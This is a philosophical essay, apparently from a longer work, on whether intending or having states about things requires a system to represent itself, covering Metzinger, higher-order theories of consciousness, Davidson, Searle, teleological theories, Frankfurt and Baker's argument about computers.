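In *Précis*, Metzinger (2005) concedes that any machine can have a model of itself, which he calls a system-model, and that many already do. Such a model becomes the experience of being a self when it meets several further conditions. It must belong to a unified model of the world that is available for attention, thought and the control of action, and it must represent the system as existing now. It must also be "transparent", which means that the system can't tell from its experience that the model is a model. For example, we experience our hands, not a representation of them. Metzinger concludes that there are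 no selves, only organisms that have models of this kind.

A transparent self-model can be wrong. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) describes Vilayanur Ramachandran's work with a patient called Philip, who had lost his left arm but still felt a paralysed phantom arm in its place. Ramachandran placed a mirror in a box so that the reflection of Philip's right hand appeared where his left hand would have been, and asked him to move both arms together. People who do this typically feel the phantom move, so their self-model includes a moving hand that does not exist.

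The device that lowers its own target temperature to save fuel has a system-model, but Metzinger would not say it has a self. He applies the term "transparent" only to conscious states, so the device's table is not transparent, even though the device can't recognise it as a model.

Metzinger's theory also includes a "phenomenal model of the intentionality relation". This model represents the system, an object, and the system's being directed at that object. One of his examples is the experience of being someone who is now deciding to get up for more juice. When a person consciously wills something, the object is a goal, such as a representation of the action successfully completed. Metzinger distinguishes this model from ordinary aboutness. The woman's unconscious intention is already about drinking, but she lacks a conscious representation of *herself as directed at* drinking.

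Metzinger allows parts of a self-model to be active without being conscious, and such parts already help to guide her hand. Her brain must then represent her, as a whole, as directed at having drunk from the cup. This representation must become available to the rest of her mind, and she must experience it simply as being about to drink. If she can also represent that state, she can stop herself before she starts, or wish that she didn't want more tea. These abilities give her self-model a use, whereas the thermostat's memory cell had none because nothing read it.

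The model also leaves out the motor cortex and the muscles, so the woman's arm seems to move directly because she wants it to. Metzinger calls this experience a "functionally adequate confabulation", meaning a useful fiction.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed a similar theory about attention. The brain processes some signals more strongly at the expense of others, and Graziano argues that it controls this process using a simplified model, the attention schema. He compares it to the body schema, a rough model of the body's position and shape that helps the brain control movement. The attention schema depicts attention as a kind of inner grasp that a person has on an object, and leaves out the neurons and competing signals. Graziano thinks this is why people believe they have a mysterious inner awareness. When the woman says she is aware of the cup, her statement draws on information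 about the cup, herself, and this supposed relation between them.

On Graziano's theory, a person can attend to something without being aware of it. The woman's brain could therefore attend to the cup closely enough to guide her hand without representing that it was doing so. For her to become aware of her intention, she would presumably have to attend to the intention, and her attention schema would have to represent her as attending to it. Unlike Metzinger's model, the schema represents attention, not the pursuit of a goal. An owl can attend to a rustle in the leaves before it has any goal concerning the rustle. Graziano's theory therefore supports the idea that a brain may need to model its own directedness to control it, but it doesn't show that modelling a goal turns the goal into an intention.

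### Why awareness of a rock is different

Alvin Goldman pointed out that a rock doesn't become conscious when somebody thinks about it, and asked why a mental state should. Lycan answered that only mental states can be conscious, and a rock isn't one. This may seem too easy, since it doesn't explain how the thought makes a mental state conscious. Gennaro and Robert Van Gulick go further, arguing that a state becomes conscious when it joins a larger mental state that includes awareness of it, which a rock can't do.

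Rosenthal can't give that answer, because he keeps the thought and its object separate. He appeals instead to the way new concepts change experience. Wine often tastes different to people after they take a course in wine tasting, so perhaps thinking of our experiences in new ways changes how those experiences feel. But *oaky* describes the wine, not the experience of drinking it, so these cases may show only that new first-order concepts affect perception. Some higher-order theorists reply that they set out to explain only how conscious states differ from unconscious ones, not how experiences feel. This more modest aim is enough for the example of the cup, where we want to explain how the woman comes to be aware of what she is doing. An intention to drink may have little feel of its own anyway.

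The objection causes more trouble for the claim that representing a goal turns it into an intention. Thinking about a thermostat's target doesn't give the thermostat an intention. A defender would say that the representation has to be inside the same system as the goal, but would then have to explain why its location matters. Lycan's reply doesn't help, because it assumes that the thing represented is already a mental state. His theory was meant to explain how an unconscious intention becomes conscious, and it gives no reason to think that a thermostat's setting could become an intention in the same way.

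### Seeming to intend

If the higher-order state is separate from the state it represents, either could presumably occur without the other, and the higher-order state could misrepresent the other. Suppose that a visual state represents red while the higher-order thought represents it as an experience of green. If the person has an experience of red, the thought seems to make no difference to what the experience is like. If the person has an experience of green, the visual state seems irrelevant. Rosenthal accepts that the thought determines how things seem, even when there is no visual state.

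He gives the example of dental patients who say they feel pain during drilling although the nerves in the tooth are dead. He thinks that fear, noise and vibration lead them to believe they are in pain, and that this belief is enough for them to feel it. After the dentist explains that the nerves are dead, they feel only the vibration. But the patients may instead be vividly imagining the pain, or their expectation of pain may cause real pain, much as a placebo can relieve it.

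Ned Block argues that a mere thought about pain couldn't matter to us as pain does, because pain is awful and we have no reason to expect that the thought "I am in pain" would be awful if there were no pain. Rosenthal replies that consciousness concerns how our mental lives appear to us, and that appearances can be wrong. He cites change blindness, in which people fail to notice an obvious change in something they are looking at. They may still seem to themselves to see the original feature, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the new one. This is good evidence that people can misdescribe their own perceptions, but it doesn't show that they can be aware of a perception that doesn't exist. Gennaro rejects that possibility, holding that a conscious state requires at least a partial match between the higher-order thought and its object.

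The same possibility arises for intentions. The woman's hand might be moving the cup away from her elbow while she has the thought that she intends to drink. Or her sleeve might have caught on the handle, so that no goal is guiding her hand when she has that thought. On Rosenthal's theory, and on Brown's, it would seem to her in both cases that she intended to drink. On Carruthers's former theory, she couldn't be aware of an intention that didn't exist, because her awareness was a further content of the intention. Kriegel's theory also rules out awareness of a nonexistent state, but it may still allow mistakes about what the state is. One part of a conscious state could represent moving the cup, and the other could represent this as intending to drink.

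Block's argument seems even stronger for intentions than for pain. An intention to drink normally gets people to drink, but the thought that one has such an intention may not. For example, someone might sincerely believe that she intended to phone her sister, yet never call despite having many free evenings. She may have had a weak intention or changed her mind without noticing, but she may also never have had the intention. If so, seeming to intend something isn't enough for intending it. The sufficiency claim can survive this, because it applies only when the goal-directed state exists and the system represents it. But a person's sincere report that she intended something is weaker evidence than it appears, even when she hasn't forgotten anything.

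### Intentions without awareness

Higher-order theories were developed largely because beliefs, desires and perceptions seem to occur both consciously and unconsciously. Their defenders also cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond accurately to things they say they can't see. The theories start with an existing mental state, assume that it is about something, and explain what makes it conscious. The natural conclusion is that the woman intended to drink before she was aware of it. Most of these theories allow for such unconscious intentions, so they imply at most that having a *conscious* intention requires representing it.

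An unconscious intention doesn't by itself refute the necessity claim, because its owner may still represent it unconsciously. Rosenthal notes that people can unconsciously monitor mental states they are wholly unaware of. For example, someone stops thinking about a problem and the solution comes to her later, apparently because she had been checking the steps unconsciously. The woman's brain might likewise monitor her intention to drink without making her aware of it. To refute the necessity claim, we would need an intention that its owner doesn't represent in any way.

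Metzinger comes closest to making self-representation a condition of agency. He suggests in *Précis* that the self-model's most important role may be to let a system treat itself as having beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, which turns it "from a behaving system into an agent". He also thinks that many animals have states that are about things but can never become aware of this, so for him aboutness doesn't depend on self-representation. His later essay *The Problem of Mental Action* distinguishes actions from behaviours. Both are directed at goals and can fail, but a conscious representation of the goal plays a central causal role only in actions. By this definition the woman's reach is a behaviour, however skilful it is. But Metzinger adopts the definition only for the purposes of the essay, and it requires her to represent the drink consciously, not to represent herself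 as wanting it. He adds that any representation of agency must include a self, a goal and a relation between them, but a system might be an agent without representing agency in this way.

Some philosophers would deny that the woman has an unconscious intention. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, argues that there can be no unconscious volition, because volition belongs to the whole person and not to some process inside her. He rejects the objection that people perform minimal actions and exercise expertise without conscious volition, as well as an objection based on theories that treat consciousness as a relation. If he is right, and if his conclusion also applies to intentions, there is a short argument for the necessity claim. Every intention is conscious, a person is aware of all her conscious states, and being aware of a state means representing it, so nobody has an intention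 without representing it. Most higher-order theorists reject the first premise, and Lycan now denies the third.

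## Can representing a state make it about something?

Higher-order theories start with a mental state that is already about something and try to explain how its owner becomes aware of that state. A bolder proposal is that a state is about something only because the system represents that state. On this proposal, a thermostat's 20-degree setting would be about that temperature in its own right if the thermostat itself represented the setting.

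### The regress argument

Suppose that a state is about something in its own right only if the system it belongs to represents that state. This leads to trouble:

1. The thermostat's setting is about 20 degrees in its own right only if a second state of the thermostat represents the setting.
2. To represent the setting is to be about it, so the second state must be about something.
3. By the supposition, the second state is about something in its own right only if a third state represents it.
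4. The third state needs a fourth for the same reason, and so on without end.
5. No thermostat or brain contains an endless series of such states.
6. So if the supposition is true, nothing in a thermostat or a brain is about anything in its own right.
7. But some states of brains are about something in their own right.
8. So the supposition is false, and some state is about something although nothing represents it.

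The series would stop if the second state got its aboutness from the people who built the device. But then the setting's aboutness would also come from those people, as it did before they added the second state. Someone who agrees with Dennett that even human states have no original aboutness can reject step 7, but then there is no original aboutness for self-representation to explain.

Rosenthal avoids a similar regress about consciousness by allowing higher-order thoughts to be unconscious. That answer doesn't work here, because an unconscious thought that represents a desire is still about that desire.

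We might instead require only that the system *could* represent the state. Step 5 would no longer be a problem, because a finite system can have an unlimited ability, such as being able to add one to any number. But the setting's aboutness would depend on a state that might never exist, and we would still have to explain why that state, if it did exist, would be about the setting.

### States that represent themselves

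The regress would also end if some state represented itself, as conscious states do on Kriegel's theory. Suppose the seventh cell in a device's memory contains the number 7. The cell could be about itself, but only if something in the device treats the number as the address of a cell. Otherwise, it is no more about itself than a house is about itself because it has its own number on the door. But if something in the device does treat the number as an address, a cell containing 12 is about the twelfth cell in the same way. So the device's use of a cell makes it about something, whether or not the cell refers to itself.

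A variant described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the same difficulty. The philosopher Vincent Picciuto proposes that a conscious state consists of a perception embedded in a concept such as *experience*, much as quotation marks enclose a sentence, so the concept can't misdescribe the perception. But quoting nonsense doesn't give it meaning, so the perception must already be about something if quoting it is to produce a thought about an experience *of green*.

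Robert Van Gulick suggests that higher-order representation may be implicit in how a state interacts with other states and with behaviour, so it would not require a further state. The encyclopedia's objection is that this makes such representation too common. An animal's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, so every creature with mental states would represent them. In the same sense, a running heater would represent the thermostat's goal, and even the ordinary thermostat would count as representing itself.

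### Davidson on belief and surprise

The regress arises from requiring that each state be represented. As first stated, the necessity claim about aboutness requires only that the system represent its own goal-directed states. One higher-order state could meet this requirement for every state in the system, including itself, so no regress follows. On this version, a system's first contentful states and its first self-representation would arise together.

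Donald Davidson held a similar view about belief. In *Rational Animals*, he argues that nobody can have beliefs without having the concept of belief. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, Davidson thinks, she must be aware of a contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now. She must therefore believe that her earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. He thinks nobody could have a stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises, though he doesn't claim that every belief leads to one.

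This avoids the regress because having a concept is a general ability. The woman doesn't need to think "I believe there is a coin in my pocket" to believe that there is one. The concept that lets her think about that belief also lets her think about any further belief.

Davidson then argues that the concept of belief requires language. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates the reasoning with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each learns to treat the other's scream as a sign of a lion. In poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, and the other can observe a response that doesn't fit the animal. Davidson calls this three-way relation between the two monkeys and the animal "triangulation". A monkey living alone might respond wrongly and suffer for it, but Davidson thinks it could never get the idea that it had made a mistake.

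One objection is that surprise doesn't require so much. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds the bowl empty may stop and search the floor. We can explain this by an expectation about the bowl and a perception that conflicts with it, without any belief about the expectation. Davidson could reply that this is not surprise in his sense. But if surprise always involves recognising that one was wrong, it is no longer obvious that every creature with beliefs must be capable of it.

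Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a similar ambiguity in "the concept of belief". It might mean the concept that psychologists test for when they ask whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. It might also mean only a grasp of objective reality or, in between, an ability to attribute mental states. Roskies argues that on each reading, evidence from developmental and comparative psychology shows that the argument has a false premise. All the premises are true only if the meaning changes between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

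Roskies also points out that Davidson's insistence on language is in tension with his own account of belief. He holds that a creature has beliefs because we can interpret it, which we do by assuming that it is rational and looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what it does. This method seems to work for animals, whose choices about where to look for food are often close to the best available. Davidson also wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who happened to stay silent. He therefore needs an independent reason to require language, and she doesn't think he has one.

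Even if Davidson is right that belief and the concept of belief always occur together, the concept might not be what makes beliefs about anything. Nobody can buy a house unless somebody sells it, but that doesn't mean the selling explains the buying. His conclusion also covers only belief and similar attitudes, so creatures with no concept of belief could still have simpler states that are about things.

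### Deriving aboutness from consciousness

Searle offers a different way to stop the regress. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argues that an unconscious state can be a genuine mental state only if it could in principle become conscious. He calls this the connection principle. He begins with the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. A man who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O. His behaviour doesn't settle which he wants, because whatever gets him one gets him the other. Searle thinks that facts about his neurons, described simply as neurons, don't settle it either. But while the desire is unconscious, Searle argues, there is nothing to it except neurons. He concludes that it can be a desire for water, and not for H2O, only because it could cause a conscious desire for water.

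Other philosophers tie aboutness more closely to consciousness. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, lists David Pitt, Galen Strawson and Angela Mendelovici alongside Searle among those who take conscious thought to be the source of all aboutness. He says cognitive scientists rarely share this view. Their programme is called "phenomenal intentionality", and its appeal is easiest to see with perception. When a red ball seems to be in front of you, your experience seems to be of a red ball without anyone having to interpret it. The programme has more difficulty with unconscious states, such as those that guide a hand around a milk jug. It must either connect them to consciousness or deny that they are really about anything.

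Self-representation is not part of Searle's principle or the programme, but adding a higher-order theory of consciousness seems to introduce it. If aboutness requires consciousness, and consciousness requires a system to represent its own states, then so does aboutness. This conclusion is close to the necessity claim, and each premise has able defenders.

The premises belong to rival explanations, so combining them creates a circle. A higher-order theorist says that the desire for water is conscious because a further state is about it. A defender of phenomenal intentionality must appeal to consciousness to explain why that further state is about the desire, but consciousness is what the higher-order theorist was using aboutness to explain. For this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, theories that explain consciousness through representation all reject Searle's view that mental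 states already presuppose consciousness. Searle requires only that the further state could "in principle" become conscious, but this doesn't remove the circle, because on a higher-order theory a state that could become conscious is one that another state could be about.

One could combine the two approaches by distinguishing a basic kind of aboutness that helps to explain consciousness from a richer kind that consciousness makes possible. But then the basic kind would need neither consciousness nor self-representation.

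Metzinger's self-model theory doesn't answer this question either. Schlicht points out that it assumes organisms can represent things and leaves open whether there is any "real" aboutness behind the experience of being directed at an object.

### Mistakes without self-knowledge

If some states are about things without themselves being represented, something else must make them about those things. Any account of what that is has to allow for mistakes. Suppose a state were about whatever causes it. If a bush in the fog caused the state that a bear usually causes, the state would be about *bears or bushes in the fog*, and it would be correct whichever one caused it.

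Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in different forms, appeal to functions. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, because hearts exist now as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood and so helping their owners survive. Similarly, a state can have a function connected with bears even when a bush causes it. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state. On her view, the state represents what had to be true of the world for that use to succeed in the way that explains why those mechanisms exist.

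The hammer orchid, which Murphy uses to illustrate Davidson's view, makes a good test. Part of the flower resembles a female wasp, and male wasps that try to mate with it carry pollen from one flower to another. Call the state that sets off a male's attempt to mate *M*, and suppose that in one meadow orchids cause *M* nine times as often as female wasps do. On Millikan's account, *M* still represents a female wasp, although frequency alone might suggest that it is about orchids. Males have *M* today because it sometimes led males in earlier generations to females, whereas no wasp ever had offspring by mating with an orchid. *M* is therefore wrong nine times out of ten. The wasp doesn't need to know what *M* represents, or to represent *M* at all, for *M* to be about a female wasp.

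Murphy denies that the wasp makes a mistake. A man can want sex without wanting children, or the reverse, so we can ask whether he got what he was after, but the wasp just mates. Murphy adds that mating doesn't always benefit the species, which may become too numerous, so the survival value of mating can't tell us its true purpose. This second point doesn't count against Millikan, who asks why the mechanism spread, not whether each use of it is good for the species. A mechanism can spread because males that have it leave more offspring, even if the population then runs short of food.

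The earlier point is more serious. The history of *M* may not settle whether it represents a female wasp, a fertile female or a chance to have offspring, because the same encounters involved all three. A system that represented its own goals might be able to distinguish them, as the man does. But a wasp could distinguish some of them without representing its goals, for example by learning to avoid females that had already mated. The earlier point therefore suggests at most that self-representation can make a content more precise.

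Another well-known objection comes from a thought experiment of Davidson's. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on these theories none of its states has a function or is about anything, although it talks just as he does. Some defenders accept this result. Those who find it unbelievable need to explain functions without appealing to the past.

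### Organisms that maintain themselves

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for that source in how an organism works now. The liver, lungs and veins depend on the heart to pump blood, and the heart depends on them. If the heart stops, the organism that keeps it alive dies. So the heart can fail by the standards of the system it belongs to, whatever its evolutionary history.

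They extend this idea to behaviour. A habit sustains itself, because each repetition makes the next more likely. A single habit is "more a parasite than a proper subject", but a network of habits that depend on one another can have something to lose. Goals connect these habits. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale in her favourite glass needs both the drink and the glass. If there is no ginger ale in the fridge, she tries the shop, and then a café. For Barandiaran and Rama, behaviour is purposeful only if the goal shapes it from start to finish. The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or find another route, and success or failure must affect what it does next. A goal belongs only to a machine's designers if failing to achieve it has no consequences for the machine.

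Barandiaran and Rama's main example is an error infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and each time the infant finds it. Then the adult hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The error becomes more likely with more trials at A, and infants do significantly better if they search standing up instead of sitting. Barandiaran and Rama explain it as a conflict between the habit of reaching for A and the short-term memory of the toy at B. An infant may look at B while moving towards A. The movement counts as a mistake because it doesn't fit the infant's own goal of getting the toy, and explaining this doesn't require a representation of that goal.

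The account is better at explaining how behaviour can go wrong than at explaining what a state is about. Barandiaran and Rama say they are concerned with purpose, not meaning. For example, it is unclear from the account whether the infant's habit is about place A or a direction. In one experiment, infants who had been reaching to their left for A moved to the other side of the table, where B was on their left. They kept reaching left and found the toy at B. This suggests that the habit concerned a direction relative to the body, but that conclusion comes from the experiment, not from the theory of self-maintenance.

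Schlicht thinks we can separate directedness, which belongs to whole organisms, from representation, which belongs to mental states. On his view, a simple creature could be directed at food in its surroundings without representing it, but it would need representations to be directed at something that doesn't exist. If he is right, the most basic kind of directedness doesn't require even a first-order representation. But this kind of directedness is more limited than the aboutness of beliefs, which can be about things that don't exist, such as Zeus.

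In a related proposal, *Desire homuncularism* suggests that a complex desire must be built from simpler ones, in parts that themselves care about something. A volunteer club's aims come from what its members want, so they may shift when a member leaves, whereas a company that replaces an employee still aims at profit. Unlike the regress of representations, this series of desires gets simpler at each step, so it can end in processes that keep each other going and want nothing. That leaves open whether anything at that level counts as caring.

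### Levels of intentional agent

Brinck and Gärdenfors also begin with representation and add self-awareness later. On their account, an animal represents something when it adds information to what its senses supply, so an animal that moves towards light by reflex represents nothing. A chicken that sees a certain shape in the sky and takes it for a hawk has added information, and can therefore be wrong. They say an animal makes a mistake when the resulting behaviour is to its disadvantage. This can't be quite right, since a chicken that hides from a harmless kite might escape a fox by doing so and still have been wrong about the kite. But they leave the source of content open, and say their theory is compatible with causal and teleological accounts.

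The chicken's representation is "cued", meaning that something present prompts it. A "detached" representation doesn't depend on the presence of what it represents. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to find a twig it will strip into a tool represents a stick that doesn't exist yet. An agent needs detached representations to reach the middle level, but it can also represent itself in a detached way only at the highest level. Someone planning a team's defence does this when she treats herself as one player among several.

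Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that representations, like tools, have users. This might suggest that even the chicken's representation needs a self, but they identify the user with the whole organism, whose brain, senses and ways of acting work together, and see no need for an inner self that surveys the representations. Their account also risks circularity, because they hold that acting requires some awareness of oneself and that this awareness develops through interaction with the world. They avoid the circle by holding that the earliest interactions involve no representations and so don't yet count as actions. A theory can escape a regress of representations this way, by starting with something that isn't a representation.

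Self-representation can still affect what a state is about. Some blind people have used a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch on the back or tongue. At first they feel only tickling, but if they control the camera themselves, they eventually experience objects at particular places in front of them. The signals are the same kind as before, but the systems that plan and control action have learned to use them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this to support Carruthers's former view that a perception of green also comes to represent *seems green* when a system that thinks about minds can use it. The comparison is helpful, but the systems that changed in the blind users were planning movements, not representing mental states, and on Carruthers's view the perception must represent green whether or not such a system can use it.

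The regress therefore doesn't rule out a weaker claim, that when a system represents a state that is already about something, the state may come to be about more than it was. Self-representation also makes some new thoughts possible, such as the thought that one will be hungry tomorrow. Both points are compatible with the claim that intention requires self-representation, because a state can be about having a drink without being an intention to have one. It might be a hope or a fear. Barandiaran and Rama themselves deny that all purposeful behaviour is intentional. They call behaviour intentional only if the agent can reorganise its own goals, for instance by committing to one and giving another lower priority, but they don't say whether the agent must represent its goals to do this.

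## Theories on which intending requires representing oneself

If a hope or a fear can have the same subject as an intention, something else must make the intention different. The most popular answer is that intentions cause what they are about. In Davidson's version, which does not mention self-representation, a woman fills the kettle with the intention of making tea if she is in favour of making tea, believes that filling the kettle is a way to do it, and fills it because of that attitude and belief. But Davidson found a gap in this account, and one way to close it is to say that an intention represents itself.

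### The climber and the rope

Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, explains the gap with Davidson's own example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do it, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers call this deviant causation because the mental states that would normally explain an intentional action cause the movement in the wrong way.

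According to Gilbert Harman, someone who intends to let go has a state with roughly the content *I will let go because of this very intention*. Searle also makes the intention part of its own content. If they are right, every intention represents itself, and the necessity claim follows. The unnerved climber had only a wish and a belief, neither with this kind of content, so he did not intend to let go.

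Self-reference can't be the whole answer, though. Suppose the climber does decide to let go, in Harman's sense, and the decision unnerves him. He then lets go because of that intention, so things have turned out as he intended, but he still hasn't let go on purpose. We could add that the intention must cause the movement "in the right way", but Davidson had already said this about desires and beliefs, and what counts as the right way was what needed explaining.

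Searle's full theory does better because it distinguishes two kinds of intention. A prior intention forms before an action and represents the whole of it. An intention in action starts the movement and guides it until the action is complete. Many actions have no prior intention, as when someone thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces the room. On this theory, the climber didn't act, even if he had decided to let go, because no intention in action produced the movement of his hands.

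The useful part of this answer seems to be its appeal to guidance. If the climber had been letting go on purpose and the rope had caught on his glove, he would have shaken it free. A nervous loss of grip would have involved no such correction. This is the test for goal-directedness, and a target-seeking torpedo passes it. Guidance may not be enough for intention, but it explains what the nervous loss of grip lacked without requiring a state that represents itself.

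Searle also keeps the self-reference because it explains what acting feels like. When someone raises her arm, she experiences herself as making it go up, and he thinks this is because her intention in action presents the movement as something the intention is causing. David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell objected that this makes the intention's content too sophisticated. They agree that an agent carries out an intention only if the intention causes the movement, but they treat this as a condition the intention has to meet, not as part of what the agent has in mind.

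Searle replies that his critics have confused a philosopher's description of an intention with the way the intention presents things to the person who has it. On his view, a toddler reaching for a biscuit needs no concept of causation and no thoughts about her intentions. Pacherie accepts the distinction, but thinks Searle would be more convincing if he could show how self-reference is part of the way an intention presents a movement. Until he does, it is hard to see how his view of the toddler differs from his critics' view, since both require that her intention cause her reach but not that she think it does.

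### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe holds that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation. A man sawing a plank, for example, can say what he is doing without first looking at his arms. She also holds that someone who is unaware of doing something isn't doing it intentionally. If the man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, he is intentionally sawing the plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

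This knowledge differs from a spectator's in what counts as a mistake. Anscombe imagines a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the detective's record is wrong. But if the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did, not in the list.

Davidson's counterexample is a man making carbon copies. He presses hard as he writes, hoping to produce ten legible copies, but doesn't know whether the marks are reaching the last sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't know it and may not believe it.

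This is a good objection to the claim that agents always know what they are intentionally doing. It doesn't count against the necessity claim, because the copier still represents his goal. He knows that he is trying to make ten copies and is unsure only whether he is succeeding.

*Setiya on Intentional Action* (2009) rejects a demand closer to the necessity claim, that an agent must conceive of its goal *as* a goal. It holds that the agent must have a goal in mind, but that requiring the concept of a goal would rule out intentional action by animals without language. Anscombe also says early in her book that animals can have intentions, though they cannot express them. So either her point about knowledge applies only to agents who can say what they are doing, or animals can have that knowledge in some form without words.

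As Ally (2025) explains in *Action, Reason and Will*, David Velleman thinks an intention is a belief about what one will do that helps to bring about the action it predicts. The belief can do this because people want to understand what they are doing. Velleman's book *Practical Reflection* opens with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why, and stops. He argues that the same desire leads people to do what they expect to do, because doing anything else would puzzle them. He adds that an intention represents itself as this kind of self-fulfilling expectation, so his theory also implies the necessity claim.

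On this theory, an intention is a prediction that also works as an instruction, as when a diner tells a waiter "I'll have the salad". But she can predict that she will have the salad only because she is ordering it, which suggests that the prediction depends on the instruction. In the same way, people may expect to do things because they have already decided to do them.

Michael Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows that once he is on his bicycle he may forget and ride straight past. Like the copier, he still represents his intention, so the example counts against Velleman's theory but not against the necessity claim. Velleman also holds that acting autonomously means acting in line with one's awareness of one's strongest motives, and Ally doubts that this leaves people any genuine power to determine what they do.

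### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argues that the capacity to care about their own desires distinguishes persons. An addict who wants a drug has a first-order desire. He may also want that desire not to move him to act, and Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition. If he takes the drug anyway, he may feel overpowered by something that isn't really his own will. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions. A wanton addict may feel torn between the drug and other things he wants, but he doesn't care which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons.

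Second-order volitions are a clear case of representing one's own goal-directed states. But Frankfurt uses them to explain what it is to be a person and to have free will, not to explain intention. He allows that a wanton can reason about how to get what he wants. The wanton addict who works out how to pay for his next dose and then steals a wallet has surely stolen it on purpose.

Frankfurt's later essay *The Problem of Action* makes it clearer that his hierarchy of desires isn't an account of agents in general. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt concludes that the contrast between acting and having something happen to one's body applies well beyond people. The walking spider guides its own purposive movement, and it needs no desires about its desires to do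 so. But Frankfurt reserves the term "intentional action" for things that agents do more or less deliberately or self-consciously, so the example leaves open whether intention requires some self-awareness.

According to Ally, Frankfurt compares idle finger-drumming to the spider's walking, and treats it as neither an action nor something that merely happens to a person. Ally objects that if finger-drumming doesn't count as action because it gets so little conscious attention, then neither should much of what skilled tennis players, drivers and people chopping firewood do, although nobody doubts that they are acting. This is a good reason not to require conscious attention, but a defender of the necessity claim can still say that the tennis player represents her goals unconsciously.

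Gary Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires. Suppose the addict wants the drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. It isn't clear why the second-order desire should be any more his own than the first-order one. He could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of *them* prevails. If a third-order desire has to settle the matter, we can ask the same question about that, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. Watson thinks this reply is arbitrary because it rules out the question without answering it.

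Watson instead identifies the addict's standpoint with what he values. He points out that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. Their question is about the options, not about themselves. If he is right, even careful deliberation doesn't require higher-order states, so it would be odd if every intention did.

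### Baker's argument about computers

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues for something close to the necessity claim and applies it to machines:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, that is, an ability to think of oneself as oneself which no ability to think of oneself under a name or description could replace.
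3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Baker treats premise 1 as a definition. For premise 2, she borrows Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intending, on which someone who intends to go home is disposed to think, and endorse, "I shall go home". This thought need not be in words. It differs from a prediction because it links the thinker to the action in a practical way that can move her to act. Baker argues that the thinker must appear in this thought in the first person, because an intention to go home doesn't merely link going home with somebody who happens to be oneself.

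An obvious difficulty is that people can intend other people to do things. If Jake intends for Dan to go home, the content of his intention seems to be only about Dan. Baker answers that, so far as this is an intention at all, Jake intends to do something himself that will lead to Dan going home, such as telling him to go. *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (2013) agrees that an agent's own agency is always involved in what she intends, but only in a "formal and generic" way. That is weaker than what Baker needs, since her agency could be involved in every intention without her having to think about it.

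To support premise 3, Baker argues that no rules lead from information about a person to that person's first-person beliefs. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he had killed Laius. A computer works by applying rules to the data it receives, so she thinks nobody could program it to have a first-person perspective. If it prints "I", the word is only another name for the machine. She thinks there is no difference between a computer's scanning *itself* and its scanning a unit that happens to be itself, just as there is no such difference when a refrigerator defrosts itself.

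Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that the argument's conclusion is weaker than the claim in its title. To show that computers *can't* act, premise 3 would have to be that machines necessarily lack the perspective. He accepts premise 1 and concentrates on the other two.

Against premise 2, Berkich proposes replacing Castañeda's account of intention with Davidson's, which requires the agent to believe that by doing one thing she will do another. Baker could say that this is already a first-person belief ("by filling the kettle *I* will make tea"). Berkich replies that the agent may only need to believe, *of* the individual who is in fact herself, that by filling the kettle this individual will make tea. A machine could have such a belief without being self-conscious. He adds that if a caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" before climbing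 it, the delay would probably get him killed.

The example of Thog isn't very persuasive, because Baker says that intentions need no words and treats them as dispositions. Berkich's proposal about belief has a more serious problem, because its condition is too weak to link a belief to the believer's own action. Suppose a man sees someone in a shop mirror swinging a rucksack towards a vase, and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that the person he sees, who is in fact himself, will break the vase by swinging the rucksack. Even if he wants the vase broken, this belief doesn't help him to break it on purpose.

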